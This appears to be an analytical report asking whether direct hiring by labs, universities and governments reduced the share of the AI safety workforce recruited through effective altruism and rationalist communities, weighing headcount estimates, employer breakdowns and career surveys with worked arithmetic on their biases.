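# Did direct hiring by labs, universities and governments diversify the AI safety workforce?

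## What it means to say the AI safety workforce diversified

AI safety is the work of preventing artificial intelligence from doing harm, through research on AI systems and through the rules and institutions that govern them. Some of this work deals with faults in present systems, and much of it deals with the more speculative danger that systems more capable than people could escape human control. The people who do it work at frontier labs (companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind), at universities and non-profits, and at government institutes that test advanced AI or write standards for it.

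Before 2023, many people working on AI safety had come to the field through the overlapping movements of effective altruism and the rationalist community. Labs, university groups and governments have since hired machine learning researchers, engineers and civil servants for safety work, and many people believe that the movements' share of the workforce has fallen as a result. This belief combines two claims, that the share fell and that employers caused the fall by hiring people from ordinary careers. The share could have fallen for other reasons, and the hiring could have happened without changing the share much. "Diversified" refers here only to how people entered the field, not to gender, ethnicity or nationality.

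### Where the early workforce came from

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find out what helps others most and do it. Scholars at Oxford first formalised the idea. *Effective altruism in depth*, the movement's own introduction, puts its following at tens of thousands of people in more than 70 countries. Its members compare problems by their size, by how much progress is possible and by how few people already work on them. Malaria ranked highly on these criteria. AI did too, which was more surprising to outsiders. Its stakes were enormous if the worries about it were right, and hardly anyone was working on it. Because the movement ranks problems this way, it also tries to move people towards the ones at the top. William MacAskill and Benjamin Todd founded 80,000 Hours in 2011 to give career advice based on this approach, and it now steers readers mainly towards work on AI.

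The rationalist community is the network around the website LessWrong and the writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky. It first gained prominence in the San Francisco Bay Area. Its members share an interest in clear reasoning and cognitive bias, and many are also effective altruists. The community took up AI risk early. Yudkowsky's research organisation, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, dates from 2000, about a decade before effective altruism had a name. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the safety tradition to Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and credits effective altruism with heavily influencing the field's later direction.

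Much of the money came from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Its main donors are Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, who give through their foundation, Good Ventures. In *Open Philanthropy Is Now Coefficient Giving*, Coefficient Giving (2025) says it began supporting AI safety researchers and organisations in 2015, seven years before ChatGPT, and claims to have "jumpstarted" the field. *Effective altruism in depth* similarly credits members of the wider effective altruism movement with helping to start safety teams at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. A second large donor, the FTX Future Fund of the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, was active for part of 2022 and dissolved after his exchange went bankrupt that year.

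Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska, Archana Ahlawat and colleagues (2024) give an outside account of how ideas, advice and money produced a workforce in *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*. They studied four sites: career advising and web forums, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They concluded that several overlapping communities interested in EA, existential risk (threats to humanity's survival) and the very long-term future had merged into a single "AI safety epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge.

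The paper opens with an imagined computer science student. She joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, finds the online forums, chooses a career in reducing AI risk and ends up building language models at a tech company, still reading the forums in her spare time. The paper presents this path as a real one. In *Episode 101* of the philosophy podcast Overthink, Ahmed said that many of the people her team came across had studied computer science, engineering, statistics, mathematics or physics, with some philosophers among them, and that they had a small canon of books in common. The community "wasn't that big" when the research began in 2022, she recalled, but it was very well funded.

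The study by Ahmed and colleagues is good evidence that a dense recruiting network existed around 2022, but it doesn't show whether that network supplied half of the people then working on AI safety or nine-tenths of them. Ahmed and colleagues wanted to know how the community develops and maintains itself, so they studied the places where it gathers. An engineer who tested models for robustness at a large company and never opened a forum would leave little trace in most of those places. Ahmed and colleagues also chose not to examine parallel groups in depth, in particular the "AI ethics" researchers who work on present harms such as discrimination.

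It also takes a critical standpoint. It appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday*, and Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, a podcast about that issue, presents the shaping of talk about AI as a form of power. But the critics and the movement agree on the movement's founding role, even though the critics are assigning blame and the movement wants credit, and that is some reason to believe them.

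Later descriptions are weaker evidence than their dates suggest. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper on anti-Blackness and AI safety, still describes an insular community with overlapping funding networks that developed mainly outside academia. But it takes the idea of an epistemic community from a 2023 work, so its description is a poor guide to what employers did afterwards. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, published by the AI news site Transformer, gives a similar account of the community's origins, in which researchers built their own intellectual ecosystem instead of joining the universities' one.

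### Employers and routes

Someone is community-recruited if they came into AI safety work mainly through EA or rationalist groups, writing, events, advice or programmes. A direct hire is someone an employer recruited into safety work from an ordinary research, engineering or government career, rather than through those communities. The community-recruited share is the fraction of people working on AI safety at a given date who were community-recruited. A few people fit neither definition well, such as a professor who turned her laboratory towards safety after reading about ChatGPT in the newspaper.

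Whether someone works for a Berkeley non-profit, a government or a large company is not a reliable guide to how they were recruited. In their 2024 study, Ahmed and colleagues stress that members of the community had already dispersed through the tech industry, academia and policy organisations. On Overthink, Ahmed described the 80,000 Hours job board, where readers looking for work on AI risk could find posts at OpenAI and Anthropic but also at Microsoft and in the UK government. A person who took one of those government posts on that advice is community-recruited, but a staff list would not distinguish her from a colleague who answered an ordinary civil service advertisement.

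### What an "EA tie" can mean

People who argue about EA's place in the field often have different things in mind. The most obvious is whether someone calls herself an effective altruist, which is easy to ask but hard to interpret. Ahmed told Overthink that not all of her interviewees identified with EA, and that acquaintances from the Bay Area had disowned the label while wearing EA-branded clothing, explaining that they just liked the community. (Her interviews may belong partly to a separate project on how alignment researchers work. A talk notice from CITP, Princeton's technology policy centre, lists that project alongside her study of the field's culture.) According to *Effective altruism in depth*, anyone who applies the movement's principles to the search for better ways of helping others is taking part, however little time or money they give. Counting everyone who fits that definition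 would give a far higher number than counting only those who accept the label.

A tie can also be the route by which someone entered the field. The claim about recruitment needs this meaning, and that route doesn't change when a person's opinions or employer do. But it can be hard to judge whether someone was recruited "mainly" through the community. An engineer may have read *Superintelligence*, a *New York Times* bestseller, thought about it for two years, and then applied to a lab because the pay was good and the work interesting. Reasonable people would disagree about whether to code him as community-recruited.

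A researcher's salary or grant might also come from donors close to the movement, even if she shares none of its ideas or doesn't know where the money comes from. Ahmed said on Overthink that philanthropies in this area had helped create pools of around $20 million at the National Science Foundation, the US agency that funds university science, so an academic could hold what looks like an ordinary federal grant with community-linked money behind it. Community-linked money is also getting harder to define, because it is unclear whether a grant from one of Coefficient Giving's newer donors counts as "EA money". Coefficient Giving directed more than $100 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2024, across all its causes, and more than double that in 2025 by mid-November.

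The last meaning concerns a person's network, which includes the people they work with, publish with and argue with. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* uses co-authorship to study how far safety and ethics researchers collaborate only within their own field. However, it compares two research fields, not two routes into AI safety. A direct hire who joins a team of community veterans will have written papers with them within a year or so, and a network measure would then place her in their community even though she was hired directly.

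Ines, an invented researcher, finished a doctorate in machine learning without meeting an effective altruist, spent three months on a safety fellowship funded by Coefficient Giving, and now evaluates AI models for a government. She has never called herself an effective altruist, so a survey about identity would count her as outside the community. A survey about funding would have counted her as inside it during the fellowship, but not now that taxpayers pay her. A network study would probably count her as inside it if she still writes papers with her fellowship mentor.

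Ines's route is the hardest to classify. Suppose an EA group ran the fellowship. If it turned her from general machine learning to safety, she is community-recruited. But if the government had already offered her the job, and she took the fellowship to fill the months before it started, the programme trained her but did not recruit her, and she is a direct hire. Her CV would look much the same either way. In an office full of people like Ines, one observer could correctly report that 0 per cent of the staff had EA ties, and another could correctly report 100 per cent.

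### How a share can fall

Even with the definition fixed, a falling share has several possible causes. Imagine a field of 100 people, 80 of them community-recruited and 20 direct hires, in which all 80 also call themselves effective altruists. A surveyor uses the label as a stand-in for the route. She comes back some years later and finds that the figure has dropped from 80 to 50 per cent. Any of these histories would produce her result:

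| What happened | Community-recruited | Direct hires | Share the surveyor reports | True community-recruited share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 80 | 20 | 80% | 80% |
| 60 direct hires enter | 80 | 80 | 50% | 50% |
| 60 community-recruited people leave | 20 | 20 | 50% | 50% |
| 30 people drop the EA label | 80 | 20 | 50% | 80% |

Direct hiring diversifies the workforce only when it brings in people from outside the movement. When community-recruited people leave, the mix changes, but the field has shrunk and employers have not found anybody new. When people merely relabel themselves, the workforce has not changed. People had some reason to do so after the collapse of FTX, whose founder had been the movement's most famous donor. Real fields will show a mixture of these changes, so a single before-and-after figure explains little.

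The number of community-recruited people can also rise while their share falls. Suppose it doubles from 80 to 160 while the number of direct hires grows from 20 to 240. The field then has 400 people, and the community-recruited share has fallen from 80 to 40 per cent. With *c* community-recruited people and *d* direct hires, the share is *c*/(*c* + *d*), which falls whenever *d* grows by a larger percentage than *c*. We therefore cannot refute the claim just by showing that EA programmes are expanding, or establish it just by showing that governments are hiring.

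The size of any fall in the share matters, because a fall can be very small. By the same formula, if nobody leaves, the share drops whenever community-recruited people make up a smaller fraction of newcomers than of existing staff. In the imagined field, adding 80 community recruits and 21 direct hires would lower the share from 80 to 79.6 per cent, with the movements still supplying about four in five newcomers.

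The definition of the total workforce also has to stay the same over time. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) uses "AI safety" for the whole effort to prevent harm from AI systems, including standards and organisational processes, and "alignment" for the narrower technical problem of keeping highly capable systems compatible with human values. As Ahmed pointed out on Overthink, people were studying biased hiring software and faulty face recognition for years before a community took the name AI safety. If the total includes those people throughout, the share of the workforce recruited through that community was always lower than is usually claimed. Adding them only from 2024 would make the share appear to fall even though nobody had changed jobs.

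### The data that would settle it

A fairly ordinary survey is the right way to measure whether the workforce diversified. It would sample people at random from a list of everyone who works on AI safety at labs, universities, non-profits and government bodies on a given date. The written definition of who belongs on the list would stay the same from year to year. A questionnaire on an EA forum will reach mostly people who read EA forums, and surveying more of them does not remove that bias.

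An ideal survey would ask each person how they first came across the field, what led to their first safety job and what they would probably have done otherwise. Separate questions would cover funding, collaborators and whether they call themselves effective altruists, now or in the past, to distinguish people who dropped the label from those who never used it. Surveyors would repeat the survey over several years and follow up people who had left. Asking today's staff when and how they joined is easier, but it misses everyone who has left, and it will give a false picture of the early years if community recruits leave at a different rate from direct hires.

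The sample need not be large. Surveying 200 randomly chosen people in each of two rounds would give a margin of error of at most about ten percentage points on the change in the share, which is enough to distinguish a large fall from a small change. Getting a list of staff to sample from would be harder, since companies and governments do not generally publish the names of everyone on their safety teams. The staff chosen would also have to respond.

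Nobody appears to have run such a survey. The closest thing to a list is a headcount like Stephen McAleese's *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, which sorts organisations and their full-time-equivalent staff by type of work. It estimates the total but doesn't record how people entered the field.

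## Headcounts of AI safety organizations, 2022 to 2026

In *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, McAleese estimates that AI safety had about 400 full-time equivalents (FTEs) in 2022 and about 1,100 in September 2025. Two people working half-time count as one FTE. About 300 of the 400 FTEs were in technical research in 2022, and about 600 of the 1,100 in 2025. The rest were in policy, governance, advocacy and similar work. At face value, the field gained about 700 FTEs in three years, enough that its make-up could have changed considerably.

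McAleese didn't record how people entered the field, but his lists show what kinds of employer they work for. We can also calculate how much newcomers would have to differ from existing staff to change the community-recruited share by a given amount. Both the employer breakdown and this calculation depend on his totals, which are fairly rough.

### How McAleese counted

McAleese listed organisations doing technical and non-technical work separately. He found them through web searches and Gemini Deep Research, a Google tool that compiles reports from web pages. Ryan Kidd of the training programme MATS also shared data with him. McAleese then looked at each organisation's team page, its staff on LinkedIn and its published work, and made what he calls an "intuitive guess" at its headcount.

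McAleese estimated headcounts at the big companies from research agendas and publications, counting only teams that worked full-time on technical safety or on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. He estimated 30 full-time equivalents at Google DeepMind and 40 at Anthropic. One reader thought DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, and McAleese conceded that he could be underestimating both companies.

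Guesses like these can distinguish a field of 1,000 people from one of 10,000. They are much less useful for measuring growth, because McAleese had only one figure for each organisation, its size in 2025. He fitted his growth curves by assuming that every organisation had been that size since it was founded, so he counted 30 safety researchers at DeepMind in 2010, its first year. A reader who remembered the field in 2015 thought that at most 30 people anywhere were then researching existential risk from AI, and McAleese agreed that his figure of about 50 was too high.

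On this basis he found that the number of technical organisations had grown by 24 per cent a year and their FTEs by 21 per cent. A straight line fitted the non-technical data well, though he also gives a growth rate of roughly 30 per cent a year. His 2022 model, which assumed that each organisation started with one person and grew steadily, predicted 484 technical FTEs for 2025, and his new count was 604.

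The 2025 tables give a second estimate of the field's size in 2022. The organisations in them that already existed by the end of 2022 add up to 386 technical and 294 non-technical FTEs, or 680 in all. McAleese's estimate at the time was 400. Part of the gap arises because the 680 uses the organisations' 2025 sizes, which overstates how big they were in 2022. But McAleese also counted more generously in 2025. His final 2022 figure for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research centre in Cambridge, was 4 FTEs. In 2025 he put it at 25, and one of its staff told him that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant.

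So the rise from 400 to 1,100 came partly from McAleese broadening what he counted. The problem is worst for non-technical work, where his totals imply growth of about 70 per cent a year, more than double the rate he reports. One reader also disputed the 2022 estimate of roughly 100 non-technical researchers, arguing for about 55.

The totals also differ between versions of the post. An early version gave 645 technical FTEs, 620 of them at organisations still active. A reader pointed out that Apart Research, which runs research hackathons, was listed twice, with 10 FTEs and with 40. McAleese replaced the two entries with one of 30, and the revised text gives 629 FTEs, 604 of them at active organisations, but the table's total is still 645. For non-technical work, the text gives 500 FTEs at 49 organisations, while the non-technical table gives 489 at 45. These discrepancies are a few per cent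 at most, which is small compared with the guesswork in the individual entries.

### Other estimates of the total

Hilton (2023), in *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people working on reducing AI risk*, also arrived at about 400 people for late 2022, with a 90 per cent interval of 200 to 1,000. He took a geometric mean of three estimates: an average of 196 technical FTEs from AI Watch, a database of people and organisations in the field; 267 from McAleese's 2022 figures; and 580 from an adapted estimate by Gavin Leech, which included a fraction of academic computer science. The agreement between Hilton and McAleese is weak confirmation, since Hilton used McAleese's numbers. The range from 196 to 580 is more informative, because the highest figure by far came from the method that tried to include academics across computer science.

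Hilton's count excluded people still building up their skills, engineers whose systems might be useful for safety research but were not mainly for that purpose, and people whose work reduced existential risk only indirectly. He estimated that about 800 more people worked in complementary roles, with an interval from 2 to 2,357. Including them brings the 2022 total to about 1,200, more than McAleese's total for 2025.

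A change of method can also look like growth. 80,000 Hours had previously put the figure at about 300 people in *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, its profile of the problem. Hilton warned readers that the increase to 400 came from a better estimate rather than a notable change in the number of researchers. He had spent three or four hours on the old figure and about two days on the new one.

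More recent figures are higher and less well explained. Kidd wrote in an undated forum comment that the field was "still very small (2-4k FTEs)". He gave no method, but he is well placed to guess because he runs one of the field's main training programmes. In an 80,000 Hours article, *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, Qureshi (2026) estimates that only a few thousand people focus on the most important challenges from AI. Benjamin Todd, the co-founder of 80,000 Hours, is "pretty confident" from knowing the organisations that the number working on misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals their developers didn't intend) is in the thousands and not the tens of thousands. He adds that 80,000 Hours commissioned newer estimates from a superforecaster, someone with an unusually good record of prediction, but these are unpublished.

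Nobody appears to have published a full recount in 2026. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a career guide from 80,000 Hours that year, still relies on McAleese for its statement that over a thousand people worked full-time on reducing risks from advanced AI by 2025. That figure may be too low, because the guide also credits BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, with reaching over 7,000 people, and counts almost 1,000 of them as working full-time in AI safety roles. If the field had only 1,100 people, about nine in ten of them would have taken a BlueDot course. It is much more likely that the field is bigger or that the guide uses a looser definition of an AI safety role.

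The field probably numbers in the low thousands, but the higher figures don't show that it doubled or tripled after September 2025. Kidd and Qureshi may be counting people whom McAleese left out, and those people may have been doing the same jobs in 2022.

### Where the staff work

McAleese sorted organisations by type of work. Sorting the same entries by employer, and leaving out the three technical organisations that he marks as closed, gives this:

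| Employer | Technical FTEs | Non-technical FTEs | Total | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier labs | 90 | 20 | 110 | 10% |
| Universities | 131 | 53 | 184 | 17% |
| Government | 51 | 85 | 136 | 12% |
| Non-profits, start-ups and others | 332 | 331 | 663 | 61% |
| All | 604 | 489 | 1,093 | 100% |

Labs, universities and governments employed 45 per cent of the technical staff, 32 per cent of the non-technical staff and 39 per cent of the two together. A few entries could go in other categories. The table above puts Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (20 FTEs) under universities, though it does policy research like a think tank. It also puts two Chinese bodies with a combined 15 FTEs under "others", and counting them as government bodies would raise the government total to 151. These choices make little difference to the overall shares. On McAleese's figures,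 most people in AI safety still worked outside the three kinds of employer that are supposed to have diversified it. The largest entries outside those three categories are the Centre for the Governance of AI, with 40 FTEs, and METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, with 31.

The clearest change is in government. All 136 government FTEs are at bodies that McAleese dates to 2023 or later: 75 at the UK AI Security Institute across the two lists, 50 at the European AI Office, 10 at the US institute and one at ARIA, a British research funding agency. If the community-recruited share was 80 per cent in 2022 and stayed at 80 per cent outside government, the overall share would fall only to about 70 per cent, even with all 136 counted as direct hires.

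Outside government, organisations founded in 2023 or later account for 302 FTEs, all but 8 of them at non-profits, start-ups and similar bodies. The figures don't show how quickly the older lab teams and university groups have grown, because McAleese has no earlier figures for them.

The employer types in the table are an imperfect guide to how people were recruited. If everyone at a lab, university or government body were a direct hire and everyone else were community-recruited, the community-recruited share would be 61 per cent, but there are exceptions on both sides. The university row includes Harvard's AI Safety Student Team, with 5 FTEs, which 80,000 Hours lists among the groups that can draw students into the field. Lab and government posts have also long appeared on the 80,000 Hours job board. The non-profit row includes the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, with 15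 FTEs each, which are better known for work on AI's present effects on society than for concern about human extinction. It also includes companies like Goodfire, an interpretability start-up with 29 FTEs, which can hire engineers from anywhere.

The 61 per cent could therefore be too low or too high. McAleese's lists don't show how many community recruits work at labs, universities and governments, or how many direct hires work elsewhere, and defending the figure would require both numbers.

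### How different the newcomers would have to be

Suppose, for illustration, that 80 per cent of the 400 people in the field in 2022 were community-recruited, and that nobody left. For that share to fall to 50 per cent of 1,100 people in 2025, the number of community-recruited people would have to rise from 320 to 550. So 230 of the 700 newcomers, or about 33 per cent, would have come through the community.

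In general, let the field grow from *N*₀ to *N*₁ people while the community-recruited share goes from *s*₀ to *s*₁, and let *p* be the share among newcomers. If nobody leaves, the community-recruited people at the end are the original ones plus the new ones:

*s*₁*N*₁ = *s*₀*N*₀ + *p*(*N*₁ − *N*₀)

Solving for *p* gives

*p* = *s*₁ − (*s*₀ − *s*₁) × *N*₀/(*N*₁ − *N*₀)

The newcomers' share must be lower than the final share to offset the higher share among the people already there. The gap must be wider when the original group is large compared with the number of newcomers. If people leave, we subtract them from the original group and count their replacements as newcomers.

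The 80 per cent is an assumption, and so are the departures in this table. Each row gives the share of newcomers who would have to be community-recruited for the overall share to end at 50 per cent:

| Field in 2022 | Starting share | Departures by 2025 | Later field size | Community-recruited share of newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 80% | None | 1,100 | 33% |
| 400 | 90% | None | 1,100 | 27% |
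| 400 | 60% | None | 1,100 | 44% |
| 400 | 80% | 100, in proportion | 1,100 | 39% |
| 400 | 80% | 100, all community-recruited | 1,100 | 41% |
| 400 | 80% | None | 3,000 | 45% |
| 680 | 80% | None | 1,100 | 1% |

Changing the starting share or allowing for departures moves the answer by several percentage points, but changing the assumed growth of the field can move it far more. If the field grew from 400 people to 3,000, in the middle of Kidd's range, the original 400 have little effect on the final mix, and the share of newcomers recruited through the community need only be slightly lower than the share in the final workforce. If it grew from 680 to 1,100, which we get by projecting McAleese's 2025 tables backwards, almost every newcomer would have to be a direct hire.

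The 680 is probably too high, since few organisations start at full size. But the comparison still weakens the common inference that, because the field nearly tripled, newcomers must have far outnumbered its old recruits. If much of that growth came from a longer list of organisations, there were fewer newcomers than the headcounts suggest, and they would have to differ much more from the existing staff to produce the same fall.

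A smaller fall in the community-recruited share is easier to produce. If the field had 400 people in 2022, 80 per cent of them community-recruited, and nobody left, then growing to 1,100 with 60 per cent of newcomers community-recruited would reduce the overall share to 67 per cent.

Todd (2024), in *Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape*, reported that the number of people working on AI safety had increased greatly. He attributed this partly to new people entering as the subject became prominent, and partly to a reallocation of effort, such as Rethink Priorities, a research organisation in the EA movement, starting an AI policy think tank. He was summarising more than 25 one-to-one conversations, mostly with senior managers and researchers whom he couldn't name. They took place around the end of February 2024, around two events for people concerned with catastrophic risks, one of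 them an EA conference.

These were conversations among insiders, who would notice a colleague changing fields sooner than a stranger taking a job at a company, so we cannot estimate the size of either flow from them. But reallocation affects the arithmetic, because someone who moves to AI safety from another job in the EA movement is almost certainly community-recruited. For the overall share to fall from 80 to 50 per cent, no more than 33 per cent of the 700 newcomers could be community-recruited. If 100 of them came from other EA jobs, the limit for the remaining 600 would be 22 per cent.

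Todd also noted that talking directly about AI safety was attracting more people than talking about EA, and that some community-building efforts had switched to it. People who joined through those efforts could easily look like newcomers from outside EA, even when an EA group had organised the efforts.

### People the list leaves out

The most serious objection to McAleese's count came from a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a university group on the list. He argued that McAleese had counted people at AI safety organisations rather than people working on AI safety, and that plenty of relevant work happens at places that don't describe themselves in those terms. He could vouch for this in academic technical research, his own area, and expected it to be true elsewhere. He also thought the list was missing many Chinese groups and perhaps some American "responsible AI" initiatives.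 McAleese put the centre at 10 FTEs, but the researcher reckoned it had about 18 doing technical safety work.

McAleese agreed. He said he was using the number of people at AI safety organisations as a proxy for the size of the field, and that it would miss, for example, a language model researcher who divides her time between safety and other work. He suggested adding an "other" category, though the published tables don't have one. The critic answered that the count also missed people who work more or less entirely on safety but have no connection with an organisation that uses the AI safety label.

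Another reader saw signs of an undercount in McAleese's own revisions. In 2022 McAleese had put the number of technical safety researchers in 2016 below 50, and his new model put it above 100. The reader suggested that McAleese kept discovering people who had already been in the field for years, and that the present total might therefore be 50 to 100 per cent higher than his estimate, or roughly 900 to 1,200 technical staff instead of 604. McAleese replied that he had added organisations but had also changed his assumption about how they grew. The second change raises the figures for early years even if no new people were found, so the reader's correction is probably too large. The Leverhulme Centre's figure suggests that there is some overcounting as well, but the critic from the Center for Human-Compatible AI expected the omissions to outweigh it.

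The omissions probably make the share of the field recruited through the community look larger than it is. McAleese posts on the EA Forum and LessWrong, had data from Kidd, and was looking for organisations that focus on the safety of highly capable AI or contribute significantly to it. A search like that will find a five-person Berkeley non-profit more easily than a professor in Beijing who works on making models robust, and the professor is also less likely to have come through an EA group. But the list misses some community recruits too. In 2022 McAleese went through authors on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for technical safety research, and arrived at about 80 people in an "other" category, including independent researchers and people on training programmes. His 2025 tables list very few individuals.

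Knowing how much the list biases the community-recruited share in one year doesn't tell us how much it biases the change in that share. In a hypothetical example, the share among people on the list falls from 80 per cent of 400 in 2022 to 60 per cent of 1,100 in 2025, and only 10 per cent of the people missing from the list in each year are community-recruited. If the list misses 300 people in 2022 and 500 in 2025, the true share falls from 50 to 44 per cent, a much smaller fall than on the list. If it misses 50 people in 2022 and 800 in 2025, the true share falls from 72 to 39 per cent, a larger fall than on the list.

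## Surveys and training programme records on how people entered the field

Surveys can show what brought people to their jobs, which headcounts by employer can't. The most informative are from Coefficient Giving, which asked people in 2020 and 2023 what had shaped their careers. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (Bergal, 2026) describes both surveys and gives figures from the second. Bergal works on the Coefficient Giving team that funds student groups, training programmes and events, and she wrote the essay to persuade more people to do that kind of work.

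### The 2023 career survey

Bergal's team asked respondents to name the four influences that had mattered most to their current career path, without giving them a list to choose from. Sixty per cent named at least one programme or organisation that the team was funding. These are some of the answers:

| Influence | Respondents naming it (of 329) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
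| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| EA conferences (EA Global and EAGx) | 38 | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| William MacAskill's writing | 17 | 5% |
| LessWrong | 12 | 4% |
| MATS | 6 | 2% |
| AGI Safety Fundamentals, an online course | 5 | 2% |

The 60 per cent counts everyone among these 329 people who listed at least one community programme or organisation, so it doesn't measure the share the community recruited. It overstates that share by including people like someone who listed her partner, her doctoral supervisor, her own curiosity and one EA conference, although the conference may have done little to recruit her. It understates the share by leaving out authors, which excludes anyone whose only link to the community was Yudkowsky's essays. The published figures don't show which error is larger, or how often people credited an ordinary job offer. Respondents did mention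 things like "my partner", but the table of common answers has no entries of that kind.

The choice of respondents is a bigger problem. Bergal says her team found them in an ad hoc way, partly through organisations that try to draw people into the field, and those organisations know the people they have helped. The respondents also knew that Coefficient Giving was running the survey, which may have brought the programmes it funds to mind. Bergal points out both problems and says her team tries to correct for some of these effects when it uses the data.

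Even a moderate bias in who receives a questionnaire can greatly change the result. Suppose 60 per cent of a sample were community recruits and 40 per cent were direct hires. If community recruits were three times as likely to receive the questionnaire, the true ratio in the field would be 20 to 40, so only 33 per cent of the field would be community recruits. That share would be 43 per cent if they were twice as likely to receive it, and 23 per cent if they were five times as likely. Nobody knows how large the real bias is, but a funder that finds people partly through its own grantees could easily produce one of this size.

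Not all the respondents worked on AI safety. The survey was about global catastrophic risks in general, and it included promising people at an early stage who seemed likely to work on these risks. Staff at AI labs and at technical and policy organisations took part, but Bergal gives no separate results for them.

The survey's timing also limits its use. Bergal says it mainly captured influences from 2020 to 2022 and warns against treating it as current. The hiring that is supposed to have changed the workforce mostly came later. The survey is therefore best read as evidence about the years just before that hiring, when student groups, career advice and conferences were important routes into the field among people whom a major funder could easily find.

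### Can we compare it with the 2020 survey?

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, published much more about its first survey. *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* (Rose, 2021), a series of posts, reports the results. "LT" stands for longtermist, meaning concerned with the very long-term future. Open Philanthropy invited 242 people, and 217 replied, a response rate of about 90 per cent. That is remarkably high for a questionnaire that took most people around three hours, though a payment of $200 presumably helped.

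A high response rate doesn't correct for a skewed invitation list. Open Philanthropy asked well-connected advisers to recommend people who were doing longtermist work, or were interested in it, and whose careers looked especially promising. It also wanted people who knew enough about EA ideas, or were close enough to someone in the community, not to "feel weird" about getting such detailed questions. An engineer who had joined a lab's safety team from an ordinary software job and knew nobody in the movement would probably not have been invited. We therefore can't use the survey to estimate how many such engineers there were in 2020.

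The respondents' self-ratings confirm this. Rose asked them to rate their engagement with EA from one to five, using the same wording as that year's EA Survey, which is open to anyone in the movement. They rated themselves much more engaged than the people who took the EA Survey did. The median respondent first came across EA or related ideas in 2015, according to Open Philanthropy, and Rose thinks most of the influences they reported dated from 2015 to 2018.

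The two surveys' results are hard to compare directly, although both asked people to name four things. The 2020 survey asked what had most increased a person's expected positive impact on the world, compared with peers of similar ability and background, which is not quite the same as what shaped a career. The denominators also differ, because Open Philanthropy reported the 2020 answers as shares of the 867 factors that people listed, while the 2023 percentages are shares of people.

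Somewhere between 45 and 100 per cent of the 2020 respondents named an EA-related factor, so we can't tell whether the 60 per cent in 2023 was higher or lower. The 217 respondents listed 867 factors, of which about 45 to 50 per cent were clearly related to EA or neighbouring ideas. The rest included "my mom" and a naturally open mind. The lower figure gives about 390 EA-related factors. If these were as concentrated as possible, with some people giving four each and everyone else giving none, they came from 98 people, or 45 per cent of respondents. If they were spread more evenly, every respondent could have listed at least one.

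The ranking of the answers is easier to compare. Rose searched the open answers for mentions of 34 organisations, authors and meeting places connected with EA, and local and student groups came up far more often than any other. University groups ranked first again in 2023. Rose also scored the influences using respondents' ratings of how much each had helped them. By this measure, university groups produced about 65 to 75 per cent of the benefit from all EA groups, and the groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard alone produced 40 to 55 per cent. This suggests that, among people the funder already knew, a few campuses supplied a large share of the recruits.

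OpenAI, one of the 34, did well when Open Philanthropy gave more weight to respondents with more promising careers, largely because OpenAI's employees had high weights and credited their employer. Some of them may have been effective altruists before they applied, and others may have first encountered those ideas at work. Only people in the second group could be direct hires, but a list of influences doesn't distinguish between the two groups.

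Both surveys also miss people who left. Rose describes the first as mainly a collection of success stories, with little about people who started towards this work and then turned away. If direct hires were quicker to leave than people who came through the community, the surveys would overstate the community's role.

Bergal thinks that before 2023 many more of the people doing high-impact safety work got involved through EA, and that "nowadays, I think it's more common that people encounter AI safety right away". This is her most direct statement about change, but it is an impression drawn from neither survey, and she gives no figures for it. She is well placed to form one, since she has worked at the funder since 2021 and her team gave away more than $150 million in 2025. But through that work she mostly meets people who pass through the programmes she funds, and is much less likely to meet,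 for example, an engineer whom a lab recruits from a bank.

Bergal's impression also supports the claim about employers less than it may seem to, because she is comparing people who first encountered the subject through EA with people who encountered AI safety directly. A student who joins an AI safety club in her first term without ever hearing of effective altruism belongs to the second group, but no employer recruited her from an ordinary career. Even if Bergal is right, direct hiring may explain only a small part of the change.

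### Surveys of researchers

Other surveys start with people who already work in the field. In 2024, AE Studio, a company then new to alignment research, surveyed technical alignment researchers and, separately, effective altruists who did not do technical alignment work. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports about 125 responses from the researchers and about 250 from the effective altruists. Nearly all the respondents came from posts on LessWrong and the EA Forum, so the alignment sample consists mainly of people who read those sites. Most of the questions were about personality, moral values and opinions on research.

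The write-up gives no figure for how many of the alignment researchers considered themselves effective altruists. Such a figure would have been hard to interpret, because people who belonged to both groups were supposed to take the alignment survey. When a reader asked how it had dealt with the overlap, AE Studio replied that the two samples gave very different answers about their involvement in alignment, which was strong evidence that they were different people. That is true, but we would expect those differences because AE Studio directed alignment researchers and other effective altruists to different surveys, and they don't show how many alignment researchers had arrived through EA.

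Another reader, who had given up on the survey partway through, doubted that its respondents were the people most readers would imagine. He expected them to be more junior, less involved and often not fully employed in the field. AE Studio replied that about 80 per cent of the alignment sample had funding for their work and about 75 per cent had been doing it for more than a year. It also listed their employers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and METR. Eighteen per cent said they led or helped to lead an alignment organisation.

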